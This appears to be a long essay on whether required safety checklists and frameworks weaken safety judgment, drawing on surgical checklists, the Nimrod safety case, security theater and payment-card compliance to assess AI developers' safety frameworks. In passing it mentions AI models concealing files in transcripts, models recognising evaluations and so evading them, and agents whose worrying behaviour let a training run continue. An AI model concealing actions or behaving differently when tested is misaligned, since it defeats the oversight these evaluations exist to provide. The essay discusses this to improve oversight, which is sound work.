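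In December 2001, Boston's fire department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a cap of 15 days. Ten times as many firefighters as the year before called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day, and the commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses in response. The following year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that many firefighters were angry or had given up their habit of working even when unwell. But firefighters may also have taken the cap to mean that any number of sick days up to 15 was acceptable, where before each had relied on their own conscience to decide.

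The opposite view is that a rule shows that an organisation cares. An employee who may have felt like a nuisance for raising a concern can, once the company has a written safety procedure, point to a policy with the chief executive's name on it. The evidence of crowding in and Karnofsky's account of how Anthropic's policy helped its teams cooperate on the jailbreak defences both make this plausible.

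Hospital policies provide some support too. Norway introduced fines to shorten hospital stays, and stays got longer. In England, a policy that appealed to hospital managers' pride and shame shortened them greatly. The safety frameworks that AI developers publish are more like the English policy, since they mostly put a company's reputation at risk. But both hospital policies targeted institutions and their managers, and a manager's pride in a good public record might improve the record without making staff more curious.

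### Compliance and participation

In 2000 the psychologists Mark Griffin and Andrew Neal distinguished safety compliance, which is carrying out required tasks such as following procedures and wearing protective equipment, from safety participation, which is voluntary acts such as helping colleagues work safely, raising concerns and suggesting improvements. At an AI developer, properly running a test on a checklist is compliance, while safety judgment is mostly participation.

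Compliance and participation have somewhat different sources. People can comply if they know the procedure and feel obliged to follow it, but participation depends more on whether they want to contribute. Later reviews that pooled many workplace studies have generally found that both are higher where workers believe managers take safety seriously, and that this belief is tied more closely to participation than to compliance.

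In this research, workers who follow rules more also tend to use more initiative, so it doesn't suggest that people have to choose between the two. But that pattern could exist even if rules reduced initiative, because a conscientious person will do more of both than a careless one under any set of rules. Most of the studies also rely on questionnaires that workers answered only once. To find out whether a new procedure changes initiative, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after it.

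The distinction between compliance and participation explains how an organisation could miss a loss of concern for safety. Managers can see compliance rise because it leaves records, but a fall in participation means staff ask fewer questions, which leaves no record. A developer that measures its safety culture by the share of required steps completed would therefore see only an improvement.

### How much carries over to AI developers

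The day-care fine is a poor guide to AI developers, at least where money is concerned. Safety frameworks rarely fine or pay individual researchers, so an evaluator seldom has a fine she could treat as the price of ignoring a danger. Anthropic's Roadmap goals, which Karnofsky expects to count in performance reviews, are a partial exception.

The explanation of the Haifa result that doesn't involve values applies better to AI developers. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late, and the uncertainty kept them careful. An evaluator working without a framework is in a similar position, because nobody has said what she must check and she might be blamed for any danger she misses. Once she has a list of required tests, she can run them properly and show that she did her job, even if the model later does harm. She may care about the public as much as before, but fear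 of blame no longer gives her a second reason to look further.

If staff still care about safety but think completing the checklist ends their responsibility, the problem would be easier to fix than a loss of concern. A company could tell them they remain responsible, and then support anyone who delays a launch over a worry that isn't on the list. If their concern has faded, a statement from management is unlikely to restore it.

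*Finding the Cost of Control* found harm only when four conditions all held, and safety frameworks seem to meet only two of them. Safety staff probably do have a norm of high effort, and a framework has weak control over work it doesn't list, since it can require an evaluator to read a transcript but can't make her notice something strange. The other two conditions mostly don't hold. Frameworks also bind the executives who sign off on releases, and many safety researchers argued publicly for such rules before companies adopted them, so they don't object to control as such. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that the people who wanted a safety framework will feel insulted by it.

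Distrust may even help a framework. A safety researcher who reads the policy as a check on her bosses has no reason to feel insulted, and may feel supported by it. A product engineer who never thought himself careless could take the same document as an insult. If so, the effect would vary between teams, and a company-wide average would hide the variation.

The known cases at OpenAI give limited evidence about motives. The company already had a framework, in place since 2023, when its designers felt uneasy about GPT-4o in 2025 and when the two employees warned executives about monitoring in 2026. These people clearly still cared about safety. But we know about them because they spoke up, and colleagues who had stopped caring would have left no emails raising concerns. The on-call staff's advice on June 27, 2026, to let the run continue could reflect a shift of responsibility or an honest mistake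 about how serious the agents' behaviour was.

### A direct test

A developer could test whether required procedures weaken evaluators' own concern for safety by planting problems in the transcripts they already review. A few transcripts of a model at work would contain something worrying that the listed tests don't cover, such as the model concealing a file. The developer would tell everyone beforehand that some transcripts contain planted problems, because staff who discovered a secret test of their vigilance might take it as a sign of distrust, and the test itself would then weaken their concern.

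The developer would assign evaluators at random to three groups:

- One group completes a required checklist for each transcript.
- Another has no checklist, and reports anything that seems worrying.
- The last completes the same checklist, but its instructions add that a completed checklist doesn't settle whether the model is safe and that each evaluator remains responsible for reporting anything else.

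Everyone should have time left over after finishing, so that the time the checklist takes can't explain a difference. If the checklist group reports fewer of the planted problems than the group without one, the checklist has reduced what people notice or report. If the added instruction closes the gap, responsibility had shifted and one sentence was enough to shift it back. If the gap remains, the checklist may have lowered people's concern, or it may have directed their attention to particular parts of a transcript.

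To tell whether the checklist affects attention or weakens concern, the developer could remove it after some months and keep counting. An effect on attention should disappear quickly, while lost concern would probably last, much as lateness did in Haifa. The developer should also compare evaluators who were unusually watchful at the start with the rest, because the crowding model predicts that they would lose the most concern.

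Distinguishing a reporting rate of 40 percent from one of 30 percent would take roughly 350 planted problems in each group, by the usual statistical standards. A small team could reach that number if each person read many transcripts, but it would then need more planted problems, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. The experiment would be weaker evidence about the weeks before a real launch, when an evaluator who reports a problem knows she may be delaying a product her colleagues have spent a year building.

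## Surgical checklists: when they work and when they are only filled in

Since 2008, thousands of hospitals have introduced a similar short surgical checklist. Researchers have compared patient deaths before and after, and some have watched or filmed operations to see whether staff did what they had ticked off. AI developers' safety frameworks are too new and cover too few releases for research on that scale, so surgery is a good place to see what happens when organisations adopt a required checklist.

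### Nineteen items and three pauses

The World Health Organization (WHO) checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud at three pauses. During the "sign in", before the patient goes under, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm details such as the patient's identity, allergies and risk of heavy bleeding. During the "time out", before the first cut, the whole team confirms that it has the right patient, operation and part of the body. During the "sign out", before the patient leaves the room, a nurse checks that nobody has left a needle or sponge behind and that any tissue sample has the right label.

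Many of these items confirm a step that doctors know prevents harm, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before the first cut to lower the risk of infection. Other items are meant to make people talk. Everyone in the room gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps and expected blood loss, and the anaesthetists and nurses raise their own concerns.

These prompts to speak differ from the usual idea of a checklist because they are meant to bring out concerns the list doesn't name. The hope is that a nurse who has already spoken in front of the surgeon will find it easier to say later that something looks wrong.

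### Five studies of deaths and complications

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, and then recorded outcomes for 3,955 more patients in the same operating rooms. Each hospital had a local project leader and the support of its managers. Before introducing the checklist, the leader learned where the hospital's practice fell short.

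Britain's National Health Service started a nationwide programme within weeks of these results, and the WHO estimated that worldwide use would prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) treated this as a natural experiment and compared the three months before the checklist with the three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations.

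Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist in two Norwegian hospitals, one group of surgical staff at a time, in random order. Groups that had not yet started served as a comparison for those that had. Haynes and colleagues (2017) compared 14 hospitals in South Carolina that had completed a voluntary checklist programme with the state's other hospitals. Ramsay and colleagues (2019) analysed national records of 6.8 million surgical admissions in Scotland between 2000 and 2014.

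| Study | Deaths, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Eight pilot hospitals | 1.5% → 0.8% | 11.0% → 7.0% |
| Ontario | 0.71% → 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% → 3.82% (not significant) |
| Norway | 1.6% → 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% → 11.5% |
| South Carolina, hospitals that finished the programme | 3.38% → 2.84% | – |
| South Carolina, other hospitals | 3.50% → 3.71% (not significant) | – |
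| Scotland | 0.76% → 0.46% | – |

The rows start from very different levels because the studies covered different operations and counted complications differently.

The pilot's results at individual hospitals leave it unclear how the checklist works. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic steps, such as timely antibiotics and a sponge count, and the overall share of patients who received all six rose from 34 percent to 57 percent. At one of the poorer hospitals, better practice explains the gains well. The share of patients who got their antibiotics on time rose from 30 percent to 96 percent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 percent to 3.6 percent. But a hospital in a high-income country already carried out all six steps for 94 percent of its patients before the checklist, and that figure barely changed. Its complication rate still fell from 11.6 percent to 7.0 percent.

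That hospital had no formal team briefings before the study, so perhaps the conversation helped. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not a researcher was in the room, but staff in every room knew about the project. It's also possible that something else at the hospital improved in those months.

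### Why the results disagree

A before-and-after study can't separate the checklist's effect from that of anything else that changed over the same period. This is less of a problem for the Scottish study, because surgical deaths had hardly been falling before the checklist and fell fastest while hospitals were introducing it, with no matching change among non-surgical patients. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider patient safety programme, and the effects of the two can't be separated using the records. The Norwegian design controls best for background trends, since any general improvement would also reach the groups still waiting for the checklist. Its results support a fall in complications, but with only two hospitals the study couldn't establish a fall in deaths.

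The South Carolina hospitals that completed the programme had volunteered for it. Their death rates were initially close to those of the other hospitals, which makes the comparison fairer. But hospitals motivated enough to complete a voluntary safety programme may also have been improving for reasons unrelated to the checklist.

Ontario's patients also had less to gain from the checklist because their operations were less risky. About 61 percent of the operations were day surgery and one in five was on the eye, whereas only about 10 percent of the pilot's patients were outpatients. But low risk can't be the whole explanation, because Urbach and colleagues also found no significant drop in deaths after emergency operations, where more than 4 percent of patients died.

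The Ontario study was easily large enough to rule out a benefit as big as the pilot's, which would have cut the death rate from 0.71 percent to about 0.38 percent. It did not rule out a smaller benefit, though it is often read as showing that the checklist did nothing. The data are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise. If the true effect was the fall that Urbach and colleagues measured, to 0.65 percent, there were about 64 fewer deaths every three months, which is well worth having. A study would need nearly 300,000 operations in each period to detect that effect reliably, almost three times as many as Ontario had.

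The same figures are relevant to the concern that requiring a checklist causes harm. Even with a hurried official rollout, deaths in Ontario almost certainly didn't rise by more than a few percent. The odds of complications after day surgery more than doubled, and Urbach and colleagues don't explain why. They took their complication data from administrative records, which they admit are a poor source.

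Published success stories from single hospitals deserve little weight. By chance alone, about five of Ontario's 101 hospitals should have shown a significant change in complications, for better or worse. Six improved significantly and three got significantly worse. If only the six had written up their results, the literature would contain six more successes and none of the three failures. Urbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that pooled three before-and-after studies and found a 43 percent reduction in deaths. Pooling makes the average more precise but doesn't remove a bias that all three studies share.

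Recent reviews haven't resolved this. *Safety of surgery*, a 2024 assessment of the meta-analyses on the WHO checklist, searched three databases but could include only three, partly because others had covered different checklists. Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, note that acceptance of the checklist remains limited in developing countries. That's unfortunate, because in the pilot, deaths fell by a statistically significant amount only in the poorer hospitals.

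The remaining explanation for Ontario is that staff didn't really use the checklist. Hospitals there reported using it in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of Harvard, who wrote the editorial that accompanied the study, found such figures hard to believe, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014). The ministry hadn't required any formal team training. Yet 97 of the 101 hospitals said they had run some educational programme, and hospitals that adopted the list early, presumably the keener ones, did no better than the rest. So the Ontario data alone can't show that adoption was weak, and someone would have to observe operations to find out.

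### What staff record and what they do

Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, watched operations at an American children's hospital where records showed the checklist as complete every time, and found that teams carried out an average of about 4 of the 13 items due before the first cut. Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading*, did the same at their own hospital in Adelaide, Australia, then tried to improve how staff used the list. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared patients' electronic records with video of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen. Salgado, Barber and Danic used audio recordings, and Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* gives their figures.

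| Study | What the records showed | What observers found |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | Checklist complete in 100% of operations | About 4 of 13 items carried out |
| Brown and colleagues | 100% compliance | 3.5% compliance |
| Møller and colleagues | 89% of items done | 47% of items done |
| Salgado and colleagues | 97.6% compliance | 73.6% carried out precisely |

These gaps aren't directly comparable. The Adelaide observers counted an operation only if the team did the whole checklist correctly. The Copenhagen observers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse who silently checked a patient's allergies got no credit. Some of the items recorded as missing may therefore have been done. But speaking is much of the point of the checklist, and the Copenhagen staff had agreed to be filmed, which presumably made them more careful than usual.

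In the Copenhagen study, a ticked box also added little evidence that a sign out had taken place. Teams carried out a sign out in 36 of the 45 operations, or 80 percent, but the records showed one in about 42. Even if every sign out that took place was recorded, at least 6 of the 42 ticks were false. The probability that a sign out had taken place was therefore 80 percent before checking the record and at most 86 percent after seeing a tick.

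Ticks on the Copenhagen sign-in also came in blocks. In 31 of the operations, staff ticked nearly every box. In the other 14, they ticked the patient's identity and the procedure but left almost all the anaesthesia boxes blank. So the record may mostly reflect who filled it in and how, and be little evidence of what happened in the operation.

*Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports on 294 operations that observers watched in five British hospitals. Teams attempted the time out in 87 percent of operations and the sign out in only 9 percent. The sign out comes last, when the surgeon may already have left and the next patient is waiting.

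In *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (2024), Facey, Baxter and colleagues investigated what produced the gap. They observed 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital between 2017 and 2019, interviewed nurses on the spot and surveyed the operating teams. The hospital had to report the percentage of operations in which teams performed the checklist. The health ministry considered that figure in its funding decisions, but nobody audited it.

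The nurses often ticked every box before the operation began. One nurse showed an observer the completed checklist on a screen while the team was still putting the patient to sleep. Nurses agreed that teams "never do debriefs", this hospital's version of the sign out, but the debrief boxes were always ticked.

The nurses had good reasons for this. If a nurse left a box blank, the system sent an error report up to three weeks later, sometimes to a colleague who hadn't been in the room when the step was due. By then nobody could remember whether the step had been done, and the nurses weren't going to ask the surgeon. The form let them answer "no", but it highlighted "yes" in red, and many believed they couldn't close the chart with any other answer. The surgeons usually led the checklist, but the nurses had to vouch for it, and some surgeons were rude to those who questioned them.

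The nurses seem to have cared about accurate records, and some resented having to make false ones, so motivation crowding doesn't explain much here. They had no way to report honestly without trouble. Facey and colleagues propose, among other things, that hospitals stop requiring nurses to chart the checklist and that the government drop compulsory reporting. They studied one hospital and spoke mostly with nurses, so it's unclear how common this arrangement is. But their account believably explains how a province could report 98 percent compliance without any visible effect on patients.

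Studies have linked full completion of the surgical checklist to better outcomes, though this doesn't establish that completing it caused them. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist for 39 percent of operations. Those patients had 77 percent lower odds of dying than patients treated before the checklist was introduced, while partial completion showed no benefit. In *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues studied 6,714 patients in England and found fewer complications, but no fewer deaths, when teams completed all three parts.

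Selection alone can produce such a pattern. Suppose a hospital does 9,000 planned operations with a 1 percent death rate and 1,000 emergencies with a 10 percent death rate, and the checklist has no effect. Teams complete it in half of the planned operations but, because they are rushing, in only a tenth of the emergencies. Among the 4,600 patients with a completed checklist, 55 die, or 1.2 percent. Among the other 5,400, 135 die, or 2.5 percent. Completing the checklist appears to halve the risk of death. Researchers adjust for how ill the patients were, but records rarely include everything that made a team hurry, and Urbach and colleagues think selection probably explains much of the Dutch result.

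### Central lines in Michigan and England

The best-known success for a medical checklist came from intensive care. A central line is a tube that doctors insert into a large vein, often near the heart, and bacteria that get in along it can kill the patient. In 2003 Peter Pronovost, an intensive care doctor at Johns Hopkins University, and his colleagues began a programme in more than 100 intensive care units, almost all in Michigan. It asked doctors to follow five steps: wash their hands, cover the patient with sterile drapes, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and take out lines that the patient no longer needed. The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months, according to the 2006 abstract quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*

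The list was a small part of the programme. Each unit had a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, staff learned about safety in general before they turned to infections, and hospitals put the supplies for inserting a line in one cart. Nurses had the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step, and every unit regularly received its own infection rate.

England then tried to repeat the result with the Matching Michigan programme. Bion and colleagues (2013) reported on more than 200 intensive care units, which joined in stages. In adult units, infections fell from about 3.7 to about 1.5 per 1,000 days, close to the Michigan level. But rates were already falling before units joined, and the fall didn't speed up after staff were trained, which a simple before-and-after study would have missed. Bion and colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend, in a country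 that had been campaigning against hospital infections for years.

That result casts some doubt on Michigan's too, since the original study had no comparison group. However, Michigan's rate started much higher and fell much faster, and England may have made the easy gains before its programme began.

Michigan tried to repeat its central-line success in operating rooms with the Keystone Surgery programme, which was also built around checklists. The programme didn't reduce surgical complications or deaths within 30 days, according to Roybal, Tsao and colleagues in *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery*. One reason may be that the central-line list covers a single procedure with a single well-understood harm, while an operation can go wrong in dozens of ways, most of which no checklist item addresses.

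The sociologist Mary Dixon-Woods and her colleagues (2011) tried to explain why the Michigan intensive care programme had succeeded. In their account, hospitals joined partly because others were joining, and the units formed a close network in which staff didn't want to lag behind. The programme led staff to see infections as a problem they could solve and ought to be ashamed of, rather than an unavoidable result of intensive care. Units had to face their infection figures, and the programme's leaders were willing to put pressure on hospitals that didn't keep up. The checklist gave staff a shared routine, and their commitment came from the network and the infection figures.

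Dixon-Woods and her colleagues, including Pronovost, wrote this explanation after the programme was known to have worked, so it can't be tested on the same case. The English programme might have served as a test. It copied the technical steps and many of the other components, but it had government backing, and many units saw it as one more instruction from above. This fits the theory, but the falling background rate could explain the English result on its own.

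### The conditions for a working checklist

Researchers know less about when surgical checklists work than the number of studies suggests. A study of how hospitals introduce them, published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024), opens with the statement that "we know very little" about what makes the process effective. The table shows how strong the evidence is for five conditions that writers on checklists often name.

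| Condition | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Training the team together | Apart from the pilot, the studies with large effects mostly combined the list with team training or a much broader safety system | Moderate |
| Leaders who take part | Teams used more of the list where surgeons supported it, and the pilot required a local leader at each hospital | Moderate for use of the list, weak for patients' outcomes |
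| Feedback on results | Infection rates went back to every unit in Michigan, but English units also collected them and saw no extra gain | Weak to moderate |
| Local adaptation | Pilot hospitals adjusted the list to their routines, but in Ontario the version of the checklist made no clear difference | Weak |
| Permission to speak up | Michigan nurses could stop a procedure, while nurses at the Canadian hospital avoided confronting surgeons | Weak for patients' outcomes, since no study isolates it |

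The best single piece of evidence for training is a 2010 study of hospitals for US military veterans. Surgical deaths fell by 18 percent over a year at 74 hospitals whose teams had trained together, and by 7 percent at 34 hospitals still waiting for the training. The comparison group makes this more convincing than most checklist studies, though the training covered far more than the checklist.

In the AHRQ study, teams completed at least 80 percent of the checklist items in only about half of the operations. Teams tended to use the checklist more fully when they worked well together and their surgeons supported it. It's hard to tell cause from effect, because a surgeon may support the checklist more readily in a team that already works well.

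The evidence on local adaptation is thin because only nine Ontario hospitals had written their own checklist. Comparing finished checklists also can't show whether involving staff in writing them helps. The evidence for most other conditions in the table is thin too, because hospitals that meet one condition usually meet several, and researchers have almost never varied the conditions one at a time.

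Michigan's units saw how many patients had caught an infection. Staff might have counted too few cases as infections, but they could not improve the figure by filling in a form early. Ontario instead published the percentage of operations with a checklist, which a nurse could raise to 100 percent just by entering data. If a hospital gives its staff one number to improve, a measure of harm is much safer than a measure of paperwork, but it is usable only if the harm happens often enough to measure.

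### What carries over to AI developers

Most of the evidence from surgery has little bearing on whether safety frameworks make AI models safer. A surgical checklist reminds people to take steps already proven to work. Giving the antibiotic on time lowers the patient's risk, whatever the team was thinking. But a dangerous-capability evaluation tests for a danger that its designers only partly understand, so staff can run it exactly as written and learn little. Neither the pilot's success nor Ontario's disappointing result therefore predicts whether the tests listed in a safety framework will protect the public.

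Feedback is also harder for AI developers to get. A hospital learns within 30 days of surgery whether its patients survived, but catastrophes caused by AI models are, like refinery explosions, too rare to show a developer whether its tests are working.

No study has measured what the checklist items that make people talk achieve on their own, so we don't know whether they are the most useful part to copy. One pilot hospital improved without any change in the six basic steps, which suggests that these items may help, but a single hospital is weak evidence. A release meeting could still ask each team to name its biggest worry.

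The gap between what is recorded and what is done does carry over directly to AI developers, because it doesn't depend on what the items are about. At the Canadian hospital, the gap arose because the person filling in the form had no authority over the people doing the step, a blank caused trouble but a false tick didn't, and nobody compared the form with what had happened in the room.

All of this could be true at an AI developer. Suppose a release coordinator has to confirm that another team spent two weeks on elicitation and that somebody read 500 of the model's transcripts. Her release tracker shows a warning until she does, and the team's manager outranks her. She writes "complete" because the team told her it nearly was. Her entry then goes into the documents executives rely on at sign-off, and perhaps into a published report. Nobody lied about the model's abilities, but the executives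 believe the developer looked harder for danger than it did.

An AI developer can check part of such a record more easily than a hospital can. The Copenhagen researchers needed cameras, microphones and consent from everyone in the room, whereas computers routinely log when an evaluation ran, how many attempts the model had at each task, and whether anyone opened the transcripts. A reviewer could compare those logs with the coordinator's entries in an afternoon. The logs wouldn't show whether the person who opened a transcript read it carefully, and careful reading is the part of the work that depends most on safety judgment.

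## Documents, audits and security theater

Regulators, journalists and customers don't see an AI developer's internal logs, so they judge the company by its published framework, its system card and perhaps a redacted risk report. The company therefore gets credit for improving these documents but not for careful work that they don't mention.

### How proof becomes the product

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described this pattern in *The Audit Society* (1997). Britain had spent years extending audits from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors rarely have the time or expertise to judge surgery or teaching, so they check the organisation's own system for controlling quality. The organisation then needs a system auditors can inspect, with written procedures, named officers and records of what those officers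 did.

Michael Power thought auditing could fail in two ways. In decoupling, a few people keep the auditors satisfied while everyone else works as before, so the audit costs money and changes little. In colonisation, the audit changes the work, and staff start to do whatever leaves a good record. At a decoupled AI developer, a compliance team would write documents while researchers kept investigating odd results. The claim that checkbox compliance displaces safety judgment describes colonisation, and an outsider who reads only the documents can't distinguish it from decoupling.

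Power also noticed that when a company collapses soon after a clean audit, people usually demand better audits and seldom ask whether auditing can do the job. His book relies mainly on British examples, so it explains how this pattern arises but doesn't show how common it is.

Drew Rae and David Provan, safety researchers in Australia, drew a related distinction in *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019). Safety work is everything an organisation does in the name of safety, such as audits, training and risk assessments. The safety of work is whether the people doing the job come to harm. They divide safety work into four kinds:

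- Social safety affirms that the organisation values safety, as when an executive gives a speech about it.
- Demonstrated safety convinces outsiders, such as regulators and customers.
- Administrative safety creates and maintains rules and records.
- Physical safety changes the work itself, as when an engineer puts a guard on a machine.

At an AI developer, publishing a framework is mostly demonstrated safety, and recording a sign-off is administrative safety. A classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons comes closest to physical safety.

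Rae and Provan take the first three kinds seriously. A company that can't convince its regulator that it is safe may have to close, so managers have good reason to pay for demonstrated safety even if it prevents no accidents. For the same reason, the work can continue for years without anyone asking whether it prevents accidents.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during in-flight refuelling, and it reached a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no fire suppression system. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led a review that reported in 2009. Its executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

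The Nimrod did have a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team completed the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, from 2001 to 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the review in *Normalisation of Deviance*, published in the London Review of Books.

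BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and the hazard that probably destroyed XV230 was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. The project team accepted the reports without reading them carefully and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off without reading any of them. On paper, the reports had an author, a customer and an independent checker, and each could take reassurance from the involvement of the other two.

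Haddon-Cave blames a "general malaise" in which the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he added that the air and ground crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing the safety case and very few of them knew it existed. He also said that in military safety cases generally, outside consultants padded the documents to justify their invoices and called the result "bumpf", and auditors paid more attention to how people had produced a safety case than to whether its argument was sound.

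The Nimrod safety case is the clearest example of people producing a document in place of the safety it was meant to establish. It is weaker evidence that the document displaced anyone's judgment, because people already believed the aircraft was safe, and that belief made them careless about the paperwork. Nobody in Haddon-Cave's account abandons a real investigation to write the safety case. But he thinks the finished document gave people a false sense of security. In November 2004, a duct of the kind that later ignited the fuel ruptured on another Nimrod. The rupture might have worried the project team more if they had known that BAE Systems had never properly assessed that duct as a fire hazard.

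There were other causes too. Engineers had introduced the design flaws in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. While BAE Systems was writing the safety case, the part of the ministry that supported the aircraft was reorganising and trying to cut its costs by 20 percent in five years.

Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the military to keep writing them, but to make them shorter and write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would set out to manage risk instead of assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). Anthropic's risk reports have a similar aim.

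Haddon-Cave cites an earlier complaint about paperwork from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what happened on the ground. In 2025 a review of British nuclear regulation raised a similar concern, recommending that safety cases go back to being documents for the operators' own use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval", as Nuclear Engineering International reported. This history fits Power's observation that official checks survive their failures, but it could also mean that safety cases are useful enough to keep repairing.

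### Security theater

The security writer Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security theater" in *Beyond Fear* (2003) for measures that make people feel safer but do little to protect them. Airport screening became his best-known example.

In June 2015 ABC News reported that US Department of Homeland Security investigators posing as passengers had carried fake explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Even allowing for the small sample, screeners were very probably missing at least 88 percent of such attempts.

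The investigators, however, were more skilled than most passengers and knew what screeners look for. Their tests couldn't measure how many attackers screening had deterred. Screeners found more than 2,600 guns in carry-on bags that same year, most of them presumably belonging to people who had forgotten them. So the checkpoints caught careless people and mostly missed prepared ones. Dangerous-capability evaluations could fail the same way, since they work best on a model that doesn't recognise the test.

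The investigators found the weakness by trying to get a weapon past the screeners. An inspector who had read the screeners' manual and training records would probably have missed it.

Schneier later conceded that security theater can have some value. In a 2007 essay, *In Praise of Security Theater*, he described the electronic bracelets that some hospitals put on newborns to prevent abduction. Such abductions are so rare that the bracelets can do little to make babies safer, but they are cheap and calm parents. He made a similar point about the tamper-resistant seals that drug companies adopted after a series of poisonings in the 1980s. A poisoner could get past a seal with a syringe, but the seals reduced the public's fear to roughly the level of the real danger, which was tiny.

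His defence works only where people are more afraid than the risk warrants, and judging that requires knowing the risk. Nobody knows how large the risk from advanced AI is. A framework that merely reassures people does little harm if the risk is small, but if it is large, the reassurance weakens the public pressure that might have reduced it.

### Compliant and still insecure

Computer security has better evidence than aviation on how far compliance and safety diverge. In *Compliance Cautions*, Rock Stevens and colleagues (2020) examined three American standards covering federal tax data, payment cards and the electric grid. They found 148 problems that would remain at an organisation that followed the standards to the letter. Experts at organisations that use the standards assessed 49 of the problems, confirmed 36 in their own systems, and thought another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere.

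Compliance experts also told the researchers that organisations commonly use these standards literally as checklists. When the researchers tried to report the flaws, they found no clear process. An AI evaluator who thinks a listed test is useless could have the same difficulty if her company has a way to report skipped tests but no way to report bad ones.

The 148 problems don't show that the standards do harm, because an organisation that meets all the requirements and still has dozens of weaknesses may have had hundreds before it complied.

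The American retailer Target was certified as compliant with the payment card security standard in September 2013. Two months later, attackers used login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor to install malicious software on Target's tills, and they took about 40 million card numbers. Target also had monitoring software, which was unrelated to the certificate. According to a 2014 investigation by Bloomberg Businessweek, the software flagged the intrusion and staff in India alerted the company's security team in Minneapolis, which didn't act in time.

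Defenders of the payment card standard say breached companies weren't really compliant. Verizon, which investigates breaches, reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had examined over ten years had been fully compliant when they were breached. It also found that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing an assessment, so a certificate goes out of date quickly. But an investigator who arrives after a break-in will nearly always find some requirement the company missed, so this defense could excuse the standard after almost any breach.

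There is also evidence that standards improve basic security. In *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, Jose Such and colleagues (2019) tested the five protections in Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme against 200 known software flaws and found that they fully or partly blocked attacks on nearly all the flaws. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson (2018) studied American hospitals that had formally declared they met a federal standard for electronic records, which included security requirements. These hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders soon afterwards, but the improvement didn't continue the next year. In an earlier study of health care organisations, Kwon and Johnson found that security spending before any breach helped less when a regulator required it than when the organisation chose it.

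Whether a common standard helps overall depends partly on how careful firms were before it. Suppose careful firms block 80 percent of attacks, careless firms block 20 percent, and a standard requires 60 percent. If 40 percent of firms are careless, the industry blocks 56 percent on average without the standard. With the standard, the average rises to 72 percent if careful firms keep up their extra effort, and to 60 percent even if they all relax to the minimum. If only 20 percent of firms are careless, the average without the standard is 68 percent, and it falls to 60 percent if the careful firms relax. A common standard therefore helps most in an industry with many careless firms. AI safety frameworks don't yet provide one, because each developer writes its own.

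### Grading the frameworks

The non-profit SaferAI scored the written safety frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received one of seven marks between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion. A promise that the company "will" do something earned more than a statement that it "may". Two researchers did the first scoring, two more checked it, and the team published its reasons for all 780 marks.

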